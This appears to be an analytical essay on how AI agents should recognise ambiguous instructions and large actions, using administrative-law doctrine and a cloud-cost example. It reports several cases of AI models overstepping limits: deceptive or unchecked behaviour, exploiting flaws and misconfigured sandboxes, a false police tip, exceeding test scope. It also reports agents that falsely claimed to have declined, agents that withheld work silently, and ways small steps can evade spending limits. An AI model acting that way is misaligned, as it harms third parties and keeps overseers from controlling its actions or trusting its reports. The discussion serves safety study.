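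The pairs cover eight kinds of problem, including broken tools and conflicting evidence. Two bear directly on instructions. The 17 models passed an average of 51% of the pairs where a detail was missing and 39% of those where the requested action was ambiguous. This fits the finding about vague wording. An agent in the cloud account would be more likely to notice that the manager gave no target figure than to notice that "bill" has two meanings.

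The agents also did not appear to ask more often when the stakes were higher. They asked or declined in 63% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of the tasks that only required a report.

Some problems came to light only during the work, and in 74% of the failures on those, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Across all the unclear versions, agents went ahead without comment in 19.7% of attempts. In another 17.8% they held back without telling the user why, which does less harm but leaves the user waiting for work that isn't coming. In 2.6% they acted and then reported that they had declined to.

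### Stating an assumption and carrying on

Agents can also state an assumption and continue without interrupting the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how often deep research agents do this. These agents search the web and write long reports with citations.

To find out what people leave out of their questions, one study collected two weeks of questions that three junior researchers had put to an AI agent and compared the first wording of each with the last. In 176 cases, the last wording added information missing from the first, usually the scope of the question (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). A language model then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three benchmarks, and the study graded each resulting report against the original question.

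The table shows how three agents responded when every applicable kind of information was removed from a question. The ranges are across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The last two are fairly small models trained specifically for research, generally on complete questions, which may explain why they almost never asked for clarification. GPT-5.4, since superseded, asked in fewer than one in ten cases when only one kind of information was missing.

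Reports on the incomplete questions scored between 26% and 65% lower than reports on the complete ones, but their citations were about as accurate. A reader can therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong subject. One question was about a drug that controls bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell by half.

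Reports with a stated assumption were no better, and in three of four comparisons they lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is badly unclear, which would make the comparison unfair. The study also graded only the first report, so it didn't measure the benefit of letting readers correct a stated assumption. A reader who sees "I have assumed you mean bleeding in the lungs" can correct it at once, but would first have to notice an unstated assumption. The reader also has to see the assumption in time. If an agent wrote "I take 'bill' to mean the monthly rate" before signing a three-year commitment, that would help a manager, but it would hardly help if the agent wrote it afterwards.

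### Questions that miss the point

Newer models still ask fairly few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rewrote each instruction in their own words, often leaving things out or adding conditions. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones.

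The models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, although they could ask up to five questions per run. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may behave differently.

Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its score on the rewritten requests (0.421, against 0.434 without the rule). So telling an agent to ask more may produce more questions without improving its results.

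Missing information alone also explains only a minority of the lower scores. Among the runs that scored worse than with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent dealt with what the user did mention but still got something wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked to see a draft or to take the last step personally, and the agent rightly stopped, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. Training agents on that score would teach them not to stop in such cases.

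Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to find out which missing details are worth asking about in software work. They had GPT-5 rewrite real problem reports without certain kinds of information, and gave 700 of the rewritten reports to a coding agent that couldn't ask questions. The agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the complete reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones. They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, using Shapley values, which average the difference a piece of information makes across the possible combinations of the others.

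Error information, such as the message a program shows when it crashes, scored highest, at 0.183. Details of how to make the fix scored 0.098, and a description of what the software should do instead scored 0.057. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. It is also unclear how often people leave out error information, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues say in one place that it is missing from 65% of unclear reports and in another that the figure is 33%.

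CLARITI, a small model trained using these results, writes questions for the coding agent. Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the problem, that the report hadn't already answered, that the user could answer, and that concerned the more valuable kinds of information. Given 250 shortened reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% of the problems with no questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions, and 35.6% with GPT-5's, though GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per problem and CLARITI asked 3.0. With the complete reports, the agent solved 41.6%.

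The full report answered only about 37% of each model's questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. They concluded that unanswerable questions do harm. But questions from GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, were just as hard to answer and still raised the rate to 29.6%, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

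When an agent asks its questions also matters. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared coding agents that put all their questions to a client before starting with agents that could keep asking as they worked. With one of the two models tested, 30 tasks succeeded only when the agent asked everything first, and seven only when it could also ask later. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. Agents may be poor at revising work they have already done when an answer changes an assumption. This favours sending the manager one message at the start, although the agent can't include ambiguities it discovers only on Thursday.

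### Teaching a model to ask

Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes one training method, CIGAsk. The method's main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask the user a question, or answer. A simulated user who knows the intended year replies to any question. The model makes five attempts at each query, and training strengthens the behaviour in the attempts that earned more reward than the others.

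Part of the reward depends on how closely the final answer matches the correct one. A further part judges each question the model asked. A frozen copy of the model, which the training doesn't change, estimates how probable the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply blanked out. The gain is

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it),

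and the model earns 0.3 times this gain, within set limits. Suppose the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply, "as of December 31, 2019", raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9. The gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward is 0.33. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the query, the probability stays at 0.3 and the question earns nothing.

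Rewarding or penalizing only the attempts that include a question teaches the model what to ask but not when to ask. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward, which can be positive or negative, based on training labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

If the model estimates that a query is ambiguous with probability p, its expected reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for not asking, so asking is better under this reward whenever p is above one third. That threshold does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so an agent responsible for customer backups would need a rule that also accounts for that harm.

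Before this training, a seven-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous queries and 41.0% of the clear ones when a prompt let it choose, which is worse than asking at random. After training, it asked on 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. Without the signed reward, the trained model asked on only 17.1% of the ambiguous queries. Without the reward for useful questions, it still asked on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored the questions, it asked on only 23.3% of the ambiguous queries.

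The trained model asks questions on 26.0% of clear queries. If 16% of queries are ambiguous, as in this dataset, about three in five of its questions are needless, because most queries are clear. The method also needs someone to label the training queries, and the researchers tried it only on small models, with a simulated user who always cooperates.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) values a question by its effect on the task. It runs the agent from the same point in a conversation, several times with the question and several times without it, and compares the results. Asking which airline a user prefers is worth nothing if both available flights are with the same airline. These comparisons train both the agent and a separate controller that predicts which questions will improve the result. Unlike CIGAsk, which keeps its scorer frozen, CLEAT keeps remeasuring a question's value,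 because that value changes as the agent gets better at using answers or at managing without them. With a four-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. Because it scores results, it could in principle take account of how serious a mistake would be, provided that the training tasks do.

Larger models may need less training. Matsnev wrote a prompt that has the agent report its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about its next action, and tested it on five models with simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them incompletely specified. On the household tasks, a combined score for asking when necessary and only then was 73% higher than with a prompt that requested a single confidence figure.

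### Coding agents in real use

Real users, unlike simulated ones, may answer slowly or lose patience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though the latter more often let it work without approving each step.

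Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to seek approval for an action (11%). A manager who delegated a job to avoid thinking about methods might find many of the questions about approaches unnecessary. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and the agent could perhaps have asked for some of that. Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to classify the sessions. It warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

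*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) finds, less favorably, that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions that software developers agreed to share, most of them also with Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The two studies are compatible, because interruptions are so rare that an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely. Much of the pushback must concern plain errors, but it is about ten times as frequent as interruption, so users do most of their correcting after the agent has finished a step.

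### Silent guesses and needless questions

In most of this evidence, agents more often fail by making silent assumptions than by asking needless questions, but the design of the tests makes that result more likely. Researchers made many of the instructions incomplete on purpose, so agents had more chances to miss a necessary question than to ask a needless one. The paired test is fairer because half of its tasks are clear, and agents still failed about twice as often on the unclear versions. In ordinary work, a larger share of requests may be clear enough, and the figures for CIGAsk suggest that even a fairly selective agent could then ask more needless questions than useful ones.

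Whether an agent asks too much or too little also depends on the model and the job. GPT-5.2 asked too much on many tasks, while the later GPT-5.4 usually failed to notice when a research question was incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 asked readily during office tasks but was reluctant to ask when working in a code repository. A company whose agent asks sensible questions about spreadsheets therefore can't assume it will do the same in a cloud account.

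A silent guess about temporary files would cost the manager almost nothing, but one about customer backups could cost $500,000. The agents in the paired test were no more likely to ask when a task would change something than when it wouldn't, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask didn't improve its work. An instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" therefore does little to protect the backups. A rule that names the backups would protect them better, because the agent could follow it without noticing that the manager's message was ambiguous.

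## Whether large actions can be recognised and held back

A manager can protect the backups by naming them in the instruction, but nobody can name every large action in advance. A clear-statement rule is meant to cover the rest. It works only if the agent can tell that an action is large before taking it, and then stops. Courts have argued for more than twenty years over how to recognise a large action. They have had less reason to worry about whether a government agency will hold back, because they can block its rule if it doesn't.

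### What makes a question major

The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Major Questions Doctrine: Unfounded, Unbounded, and Confounded* (2024) that the doctrine has no workable test for "major". He says the Supreme Court has made no serious effort to define the doctrine's outer limits, and that the criteria it uses look arbitrary and may inevitably do so.

Levin traces the problem to the tobacco case of 2000. Justice O'Connor gave several reasons for calling that case extraordinary. Tobacco fitted badly into a statute about safe and effective products, the FDA had assured Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and tobacco had a "unique political history". Levin can only guess what that phrase means, and O'Connor didn't say which reason mattered most. Commentators then speculated that the new category was for agencies that enlarge their own power, stray into new fields,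 or bypass an elected Congress. Levin also worries that an ill-defined term politicises the Court's decisions. An AI agent that leans towards finishing its task could similarly judge most actions to be small.

Levin thinks the usual justifications don't show where to draw the line between large and small actions. If the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress alone, that applies to small laws as much as large ones. The line is easier to draw for an AI agent, because the reason for restraining it is the harm it might do to its principal and to others, and harm varies in size.

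Justice Gorsuch suggested a low bar for the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia*. Max Sarinsky writes in *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment) that Gorsuch's concurrence would apply the doctrine to actions with "political significance" alone, or to those that cost private parties "billions of dollars". Sarinsky points out that $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion. At the same ratio, about one part in 15,000, a company with $30 million in revenue would treat a $2,000 purchase as a major question. Some lower courts have nevertheless applied the doctrine on significance alone.

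Sarinsky thinks the tariff decision confirms a narrower test. The claimed power must be unheralded (nobody has used the statute that way before), transform the role of whoever claims it, and have great economic and political significance. The power plant rule met this test because it was unprecedented and would have turned an environmental regulator into an energy regulator. Sarinsky counts five or six justices in favour, but three of them seem to reject the doctrine altogether, and their votes don't show which test they would choose if they had to apply one. The three dissenters would start from significance and consider novelty later, when asking whether Congress had given clear permission.

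The choice of test would matter in the cloud account. A $504,000 commitment is significant by any standard the company is likely to use. But if the agent signed a one-year commitment last year, the new one is not unheralded, and the special rule wouldn't apply under the narrower test.

*The New Nondelegation*, a *Texas Law Review* essay defending the doctrine, concedes that the doctrine's boundaries "remain undetermined". The essay treats the matter as one of degree. Courts already accept that the more power Congress hands over, the more tightly it must define how the agency may use it, and this sliding scale has no point at which a question suddenly becomes major. The essay admits the drawback that judges must weigh one indefinite quantity against another.

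The recent cases support the defenders, since few were close to any plausible threshold for a large action. The eviction ban covered at least 80% of the country and up to 17 million tenants, and a rule on vaccination and testing covered about 84 million workers. But the essay also counts an older case about workplace benzene exposure, where the stricter limit would have reduced exposure for only 35,000 employees, at enormous cost to their employers. The number of people affected is evidently not enough by itself to determine whether an action is large.

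The essay's most useful point for AI agents is that a claimed power should be measured by everything it would permit. In the eviction case, the Court asked what else the government's reading would allow, such as free grocery deliveries to the sick or free computers for people working from home, and found no limit. The essay grants that this is slippery-slope reasoning but defends it because the issue is how much power Congress delegated, whatever the agency has done with it so far. An agent can test its own reading of an instruction in the same way. If "get our cloud bill down" permits deleting the backups because storage costs money, it also permits deleting the live customer database.

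### Five markers in the cloud account

A principal can decide which features make an action large for its particular business, and software can check for some of them before the agent acts. Five possible features are how much money the action commits, whether it can be undone, whether it affects third parties, whether it needs new access, and whether it departs from past practice. The table applies them to the four ways of cutting the bill, assuming the company has never signed a commitment or deleted customer backups before.

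| Action | Money committed | Permanent | Affects outsiders | Needs new access | New to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | None | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shut down idle machines | None | Usually not | Probably not | No | No |
| Sign three-year commitment | $504,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delete customer backups | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Money is the easiest marker to measure, but an agent can easily measure the wrong amount. If the provider asks for nothing upfront, the only visible effect of the commitment is a $6,000 drop in the monthly bill, but the agent should count the $504,000 the company now owes. Measuring money also wouldn't identify deleting the backups as a large action, because deleting them costs nothing.

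A test for irreversibility would flag both large actions, but it would also flag deleting the temporary files, which nobody wants. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts the agent hasn't checked. An idle machine that has been stopped can be restarted in minutes, but some cloud providers wipe a machine's temporary disks when it stops. And if the machine was needed to produce quarterly accounts due on Saturday, restarting it on Monday would be too late to meet the deadline.

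Classifying tools as Liu and colleagues did in their paired test would help a little. Of their 541 tools, 246 only look things up, 119 check whether a step is valid, and 176 change something. A developer can attach these labels before any task begins, so that the agent can use about two-thirds of these tools without any risk of deleting or buying something. But the labels don't separate small changes from large ones, because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or a customer backup.

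Those two deletions differ in their effects on third parties. These effects are hard to see from inside an account, where a folder of customer records may look like any other folder, so the company would have to label such folders itself.

Needing new access would be a good marker of a large action for an agent that started with very little access. The agent in this example has administrator rights, so it never needs to request more, and that column in the table is useless. The column would be useful if someone had put a deletion lock on the backups, because an agent that has to remove a lock should infer that somebody wanted the contents kept.

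An agent can check whether an action departs from past practice, much as courts ask whether an agency is claiming an unheralded power. This test works poorly if the agent looks only at its own history, because everything a new agent does is unprecedented. The company's history is a better guide, and it may show that nobody there has ever deleted a customer backup to save money. But a precedent shouldn't automatically justify a large action, since a $504,000 contract is still large even if the company signed one for $150,000 last year.

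Only novelty sorts all four actions in the table correctly, and it would miss the three-year commitment if the company had signed one before. A combination of the other markers is more dependable. An action could count as large if nobody can undo it and it either commits more than a set sum, say $10,000, or affects people outside the company. Under this rule, the commitment and the backups are large, while the temporary files and the idle machines are not. New access and novelty would be reasons for the agent to re-examine an action.

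Levin could fairly ask why the line is at $10,000, which is as arbitrary as $2 billion. The arbitrariness matters much less here, because an agent that wrongly treats a $12,000 purchase as large usually loses only the time the manager takes to answer a message. The principal can set a crude, low limit and raise it if the questions become a nuisance.

### Small steps that add up

A limit on each action can fail when the actions are small and numerous. Suppose the provider sells three-year commitments machine by machine, at $9,000 each, and the company runs 56 machines. The agent could buy all 56 without passing the $10,000 limit, and the company would owe the same $504,000. The agent need not intend to evade the limit, since the provider's order form may simply work this way. The agent could also delete the backups one file at a time. Seven years of daily backups make about 2,555 files, and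 losing any one of them would hardly matter.

A running total solves most of this problem. The agent adds up everything it has committed on its own authority, and it asks before any step that would take the sum over the limit. If x₁ is the cost of the first step, x₂ the cost of the second, and so on, the agent must ask before step n when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > T,

where T is the limit. With T at $10,000, the agent can buy a commitment for one machine but must ask before the second, which would bring the total to $18,000. Its unapproved commitments can't exceed $10,000, however many steps it takes.

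When the agent asks for approval, it should describe what its planned steps add up to. A busy manager might well approve "May I spend another $9,000?" 55 times in a row. The agent should instead ask once whether it may buy commitments for all 56 machines, for $504,000 in total.

If the total restarts every Friday, an agent could still commit $9,000 a week, or $468,000 a year, without asking. If the agent divides the work among ten helper agents and each has its own total, together they could commit $100,000, so one total should cover all of them. Savings shouldn't reduce the total either. Otherwise, an agent that saved $20,000 by shutting down machines could commit the same amount to something else without asking.

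Addition works less well for the backups. If each file is a full copy, deleting the last one does far more harm than deleting the first, but each deletion adds one to a simple count. For data, it would be better to measure what remains and require the agent to ask before leaving fewer than a set number of copies.

An agent that applied the reasoning from the eviction case would notice the problem even earlier. Its reason for deleting the first backup, that storage costs money, applies equally to the other 2,554. In effect, the agent is claiming that it may delete them all, so it needs permission before deleting the first. A running total is still a useful precaution, because an agent that wants to continue may persuade itself that its reason applies only to the current file.

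### What agents have done

Developers have reported several cases of models going beyond their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA, states, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The entertainment reporter Alyssa Ray writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the company found what it considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do, and it didn't check back for further directions.

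Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a restriction was meant to protect, and got round a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government bodies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and that the White House has directed AI firms to secure their systems.

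One of the incidents began with a very open-ended instruction. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks for webpages picked at random and then carry them out. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Prokerala, it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank.

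Sending the tip cost nothing, so a limit on spending would have allowed it. The relevant sign of a large action here is its effect on other people, and the police pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The instruction to perform example tasks literally covers filling in a form, much as "make sure the kids have fun" literally covers hiring an alligator. A person given the same task would presumably have noticed that this form was different.

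Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a further incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This rate is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work, in which nobody tells them to break into a network.

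### Three kinds of failure

An agent that takes a large action without permission may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may have misjudged the size of the action, for instance by deleting old backups without realising they were the only copies. It may have misread its permission and taken "get our cloud bill down" to cover contracts. Or it may have known the limit and gone past it anyway.

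Only the first two failures are problems of interpretation. Better markers help an agent judge how large an action is, and clearer instructions or a well-timed question help it understand what it is permitted to do. These remedies do little to stop an agent that crosses limits it already understands, because it may cross a clearer limit too. More capable models won't necessarily be better at stopping, because Liu and colleagues found that agents' ability to hold back was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks.

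Published accounts often don't show which failure occurred. When OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, it may have treated $31.43 as too small to mention, or interpreted the request as including the purchase. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to check back fits any of the three explanations, though the deception that OpenAI reported makes the third more worrying. A model that works around a restriction has detected it, but may have treated it as a technical fault.

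An agent can also mistake access for permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. The review found no case of a model breaking out of a test environment built with the company's sandbox tools, which are meant to isolate the model from outside systems. But it did find that people had set up some environments wrongly and that models had made use of the mistakes. Administrator access to a cloud account can lead to the same misunderstanding, because it lets the agent do many things nobody has asked it to do.

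Developers can sometimes distinguish the failures by changing one fact and running the episode again. A model that attacks a real system during a test may believe that the system is simulated, in which case it has misread the situation. Anthropic examined this possibility for its earlier cybersecurity incidents by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This points towards the third failure but isn't conclusive, because the model may still have thought real harm was unlikely.

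Anthropic says that in these incidents the models kept to a narrow scope, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done. It thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But milder failures can happen without such an instruction, as the false tip to the police did.

A company could use the same method on its own agent. Suppose the agent deletes the backups in a test copy of the cloud account. The company restores the copy, adds a note that no other copies exist, and runs the task again. If the agent now leaves the backups alone, it had probably misjudged the size of the action. If it deletes them again, the company adds "Don't delete customer backups" to the instruction. If the agent then stops, it had probably misread what it was allowed to do. If it still deletes them, it is ignoring a limit,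 and rewording the message is unlikely to help.

Such an agent needs an external restraint. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, to detect when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. For the cloud account, a login that can't delete backups would be a simpler restraint. Both restraints work without the agent's cooperation, but the company still has to decide beforehand which actions are large enough to block.

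## Who checks the agent's reading

A login that can't delete backups protects them however the agent interprets the manager's instructions. But access restrictions can't settle whether "our cloud bill" means the invoice or the rate of spending. When a government agency misreads its statute, a court can correct it, and since *Loper Bright* the court no longer has to accept a reading just because it is reasonable. An AI agent usually has no one with similar authority to correct how it reads its instructions.

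The manager can object to the agent's reading afterwards, but a court does more than that. People harmed by a rule can sue even if the government agency and Congress are both content with it, whereas the customers whose data is in the backups will probably never hear of the agent's plan. A judge also publishes reasons that later courts follow.

### How judges review what they can't judge

Courts often know much less than the government agencies they review. Justice Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, reportedly admitted during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

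Judges partly got around this by examining how an agency had reached its decision, which mostly doesn't require technical expertise. The agency must give reasons and keep a record of the evidence it considered. After *Overton Park* (1971), courts used the whole record to check whether the agency had weighed the relevant factors without a clear error of judgment. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court had them also check whether the agency had addressed important aspects of the problem, answered reasonable alternatives and explained any change of course.

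Courts also reject justifications that an agency makes up after its decision. This rule comes from *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a dispute over managers who bought shares in their company while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission ruled against them, relying on principles that it thought courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the Commission's order. The Commission might have been able to justify the order in another way, but the Court would consider only the grounds on which it had acted. Courts are more lenient with other institutions. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

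The *Chenery* rule doesn't necessarily change the outcome. The Commission reconsidered the matter, rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

Suppose the agent deletes the cloud account's backups on Thursday and records only that storage costs money. On Monday the manager objects, and the agent finds a company policy that allows deletion after seven years. The manager may be relieved, but under the *Chenery* rule the policy wouldn't count in the agent's favour, because the agent hadn't read it when it acted. That seems right if the manager is deciding how far to trust the agent next time. The manager can apply the rule only if the agent wrote down its reasons before the deletion.

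### Reasons from an AI system

Caputo's 2025 paper applies these tools to AI systems that help to govern AI. People who can't judge whether a system's decision is correct can still require it to give reasons and follow a set procedure, which Caputo thinks would offer at least a partial guarantee. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the working that a model writes before it answers, might strengthen that guarantee. So might interpretability research, in which scientists study the computations inside the model. Caputo suggests that such methods could eventually provide more assurance than courts get from human officials, but presents all this as a starting point that still needs to be turned into rules for delegation.

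In a 2026 article on AI in government agencies, Caputo warns that a model's written explanation of a decision may sound plausible while citing factors that played no part in it, or evidence that isn't in the record. If the model has reasons, they lie in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet read. A reviewer who applied *Chenery* to such an explanation would be judging the decision on grounds the model never acted on. Caputo therefore wants explanations to cite specific items in the record, so that people can check them and test whether the system behaves as it claims in similar cases. For example, if the agent says it left a machine running because of a quarterly job, the company can remove the job from a test copy of the account and see whether the agent then shuts the machine down.

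Human officials have a similar problem, since psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgment. A written record therefore holds officials to what they say they did. An AI agent's stated reasons can be imperfect and still be about as useful as an official's.

Caputo also proposes that AI systems oversee other AI systems. Running another copy of a model is cheap, so an AI overseer could check every decision instead of a sample, and pass the hard ones to people. Since people tend to approve whatever a system recommends, Caputo would monitor how quickly each human reviewer approves cases and how often they overrule the system.

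Procedure can also become a burden. In one of Caputo's examples, the EPA took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation to change one number in an air-quality standard. Caputo concedes that auditing AI systems would add to this burden if the resources it required grew as fast as the systems' complexity. An agent that had to write a page before deleting each temporary file would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

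### Should the reviewer decide what is large?

In *Right Diagnosis, Wrong Remedy*, an essay written before *Loper Bright*, the law professor Thomas Merrill argues that the major questions doctrine makes judges do political science. To decide whether a question is major, they have to consider how controversial it is, how much money and how many people it affects, and whether Congress has tried and failed to legislate. Only one factor, whether the agency has departed from settled practice, draws on a judge's usual skills. The factors have no fixed weights, and Merrill can't tell whether Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia* contains three, five or eight of them. The doctrine thus gives the most consequential policy choices to courts, which lack the expertise and accountability that the *Chevron* Court attributed to government agencies.

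Merrill would have courts decide for themselves what area Congress had authorised a government agency to regulate, and then give the agency a good deal of leeway within it. Courts would look more closely at the statute if the agency's action was unprecedented or greatly enlarged its power. Merrill admits that the edge of the area won't always be clear, but thinks it is much clearer than the line between major and minor questions.

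Only some of these objections apply to a program that reviews an AI agent. Cloud bills aren't politically controversial, the manager can set the sum that counts as large, and a program can add up the payments a contract would require at least as well as a judge could. Expertise is more of a problem, because a reviewing model may not know what the company has promised its customers. The objection about unweighted factors applies in full if the company only tells a model to block anything "major". Merrill's division of labour would work better. The reviewer would decide whether the task includes signing contracts or deleting customer data, and the agent would decide which idle machine to stop first.

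Merrill also worries about the cases that a rule for major questions leaves out. In one such case, a veteran didn't get his disability benefits back after active duty because nobody had told him that a regulation required a new application. Two courts upheld the regulation under *Chevron* without examining it in detail. Similarly, an agent that wrongly closes one customer's account does that customer a great deal of harm, but a reviewer that looks only at actions that are large by the company's standards would miss it.

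### When model interpreters disagree

A reviewing model has to interpret rules too, and He and colleagues tested how consistently models do so. In their comparison with the law, writing a model's training principles is like legislating, judging whether a response complies is like ruling in court, and training the model on those judgments is like enforcement. Legislatures leave records of their debates that help later readers interpret laws, and courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to follow. Without such safeguards, a reviewing model might read "minimize harm" as covering only physical harm in one case and reputational damage in the next, and training would use both judgments.

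For the test, they turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules and drew 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot's responses complied with the rules, applying all 56 to 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed to all 5,000.

The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges say that a response complies, the entropy is

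H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the five judges' votes, in bits, is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed about a rule on recognising equality in 94% of conversations, and about a rule on freedom of thought and religion in 21%.

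One remedy was to prescribe a method of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted 12 methods from legal practice, such as following the words' ordinary meaning, serving the rule's purpose, and treating a list as complete. The table gives the panel's average entropy with no prescribed method and with the methods that produced the least and most disagreement.

| Rule, shortened | No method | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
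|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Seek only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Prescribing a method usually helped, but no method was best for every rule. A method could also create disagreement in conversations where the judges had previously agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 methods removed more disagreement than it added, on average.

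The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and one larger model judged them using each of the 12 methods in turn, to simulate 12 interpreters. For the five rules tested this way, entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. For example, changing "Minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Because one model made all the judgments, these figures don't show that five different models would agree as closely.

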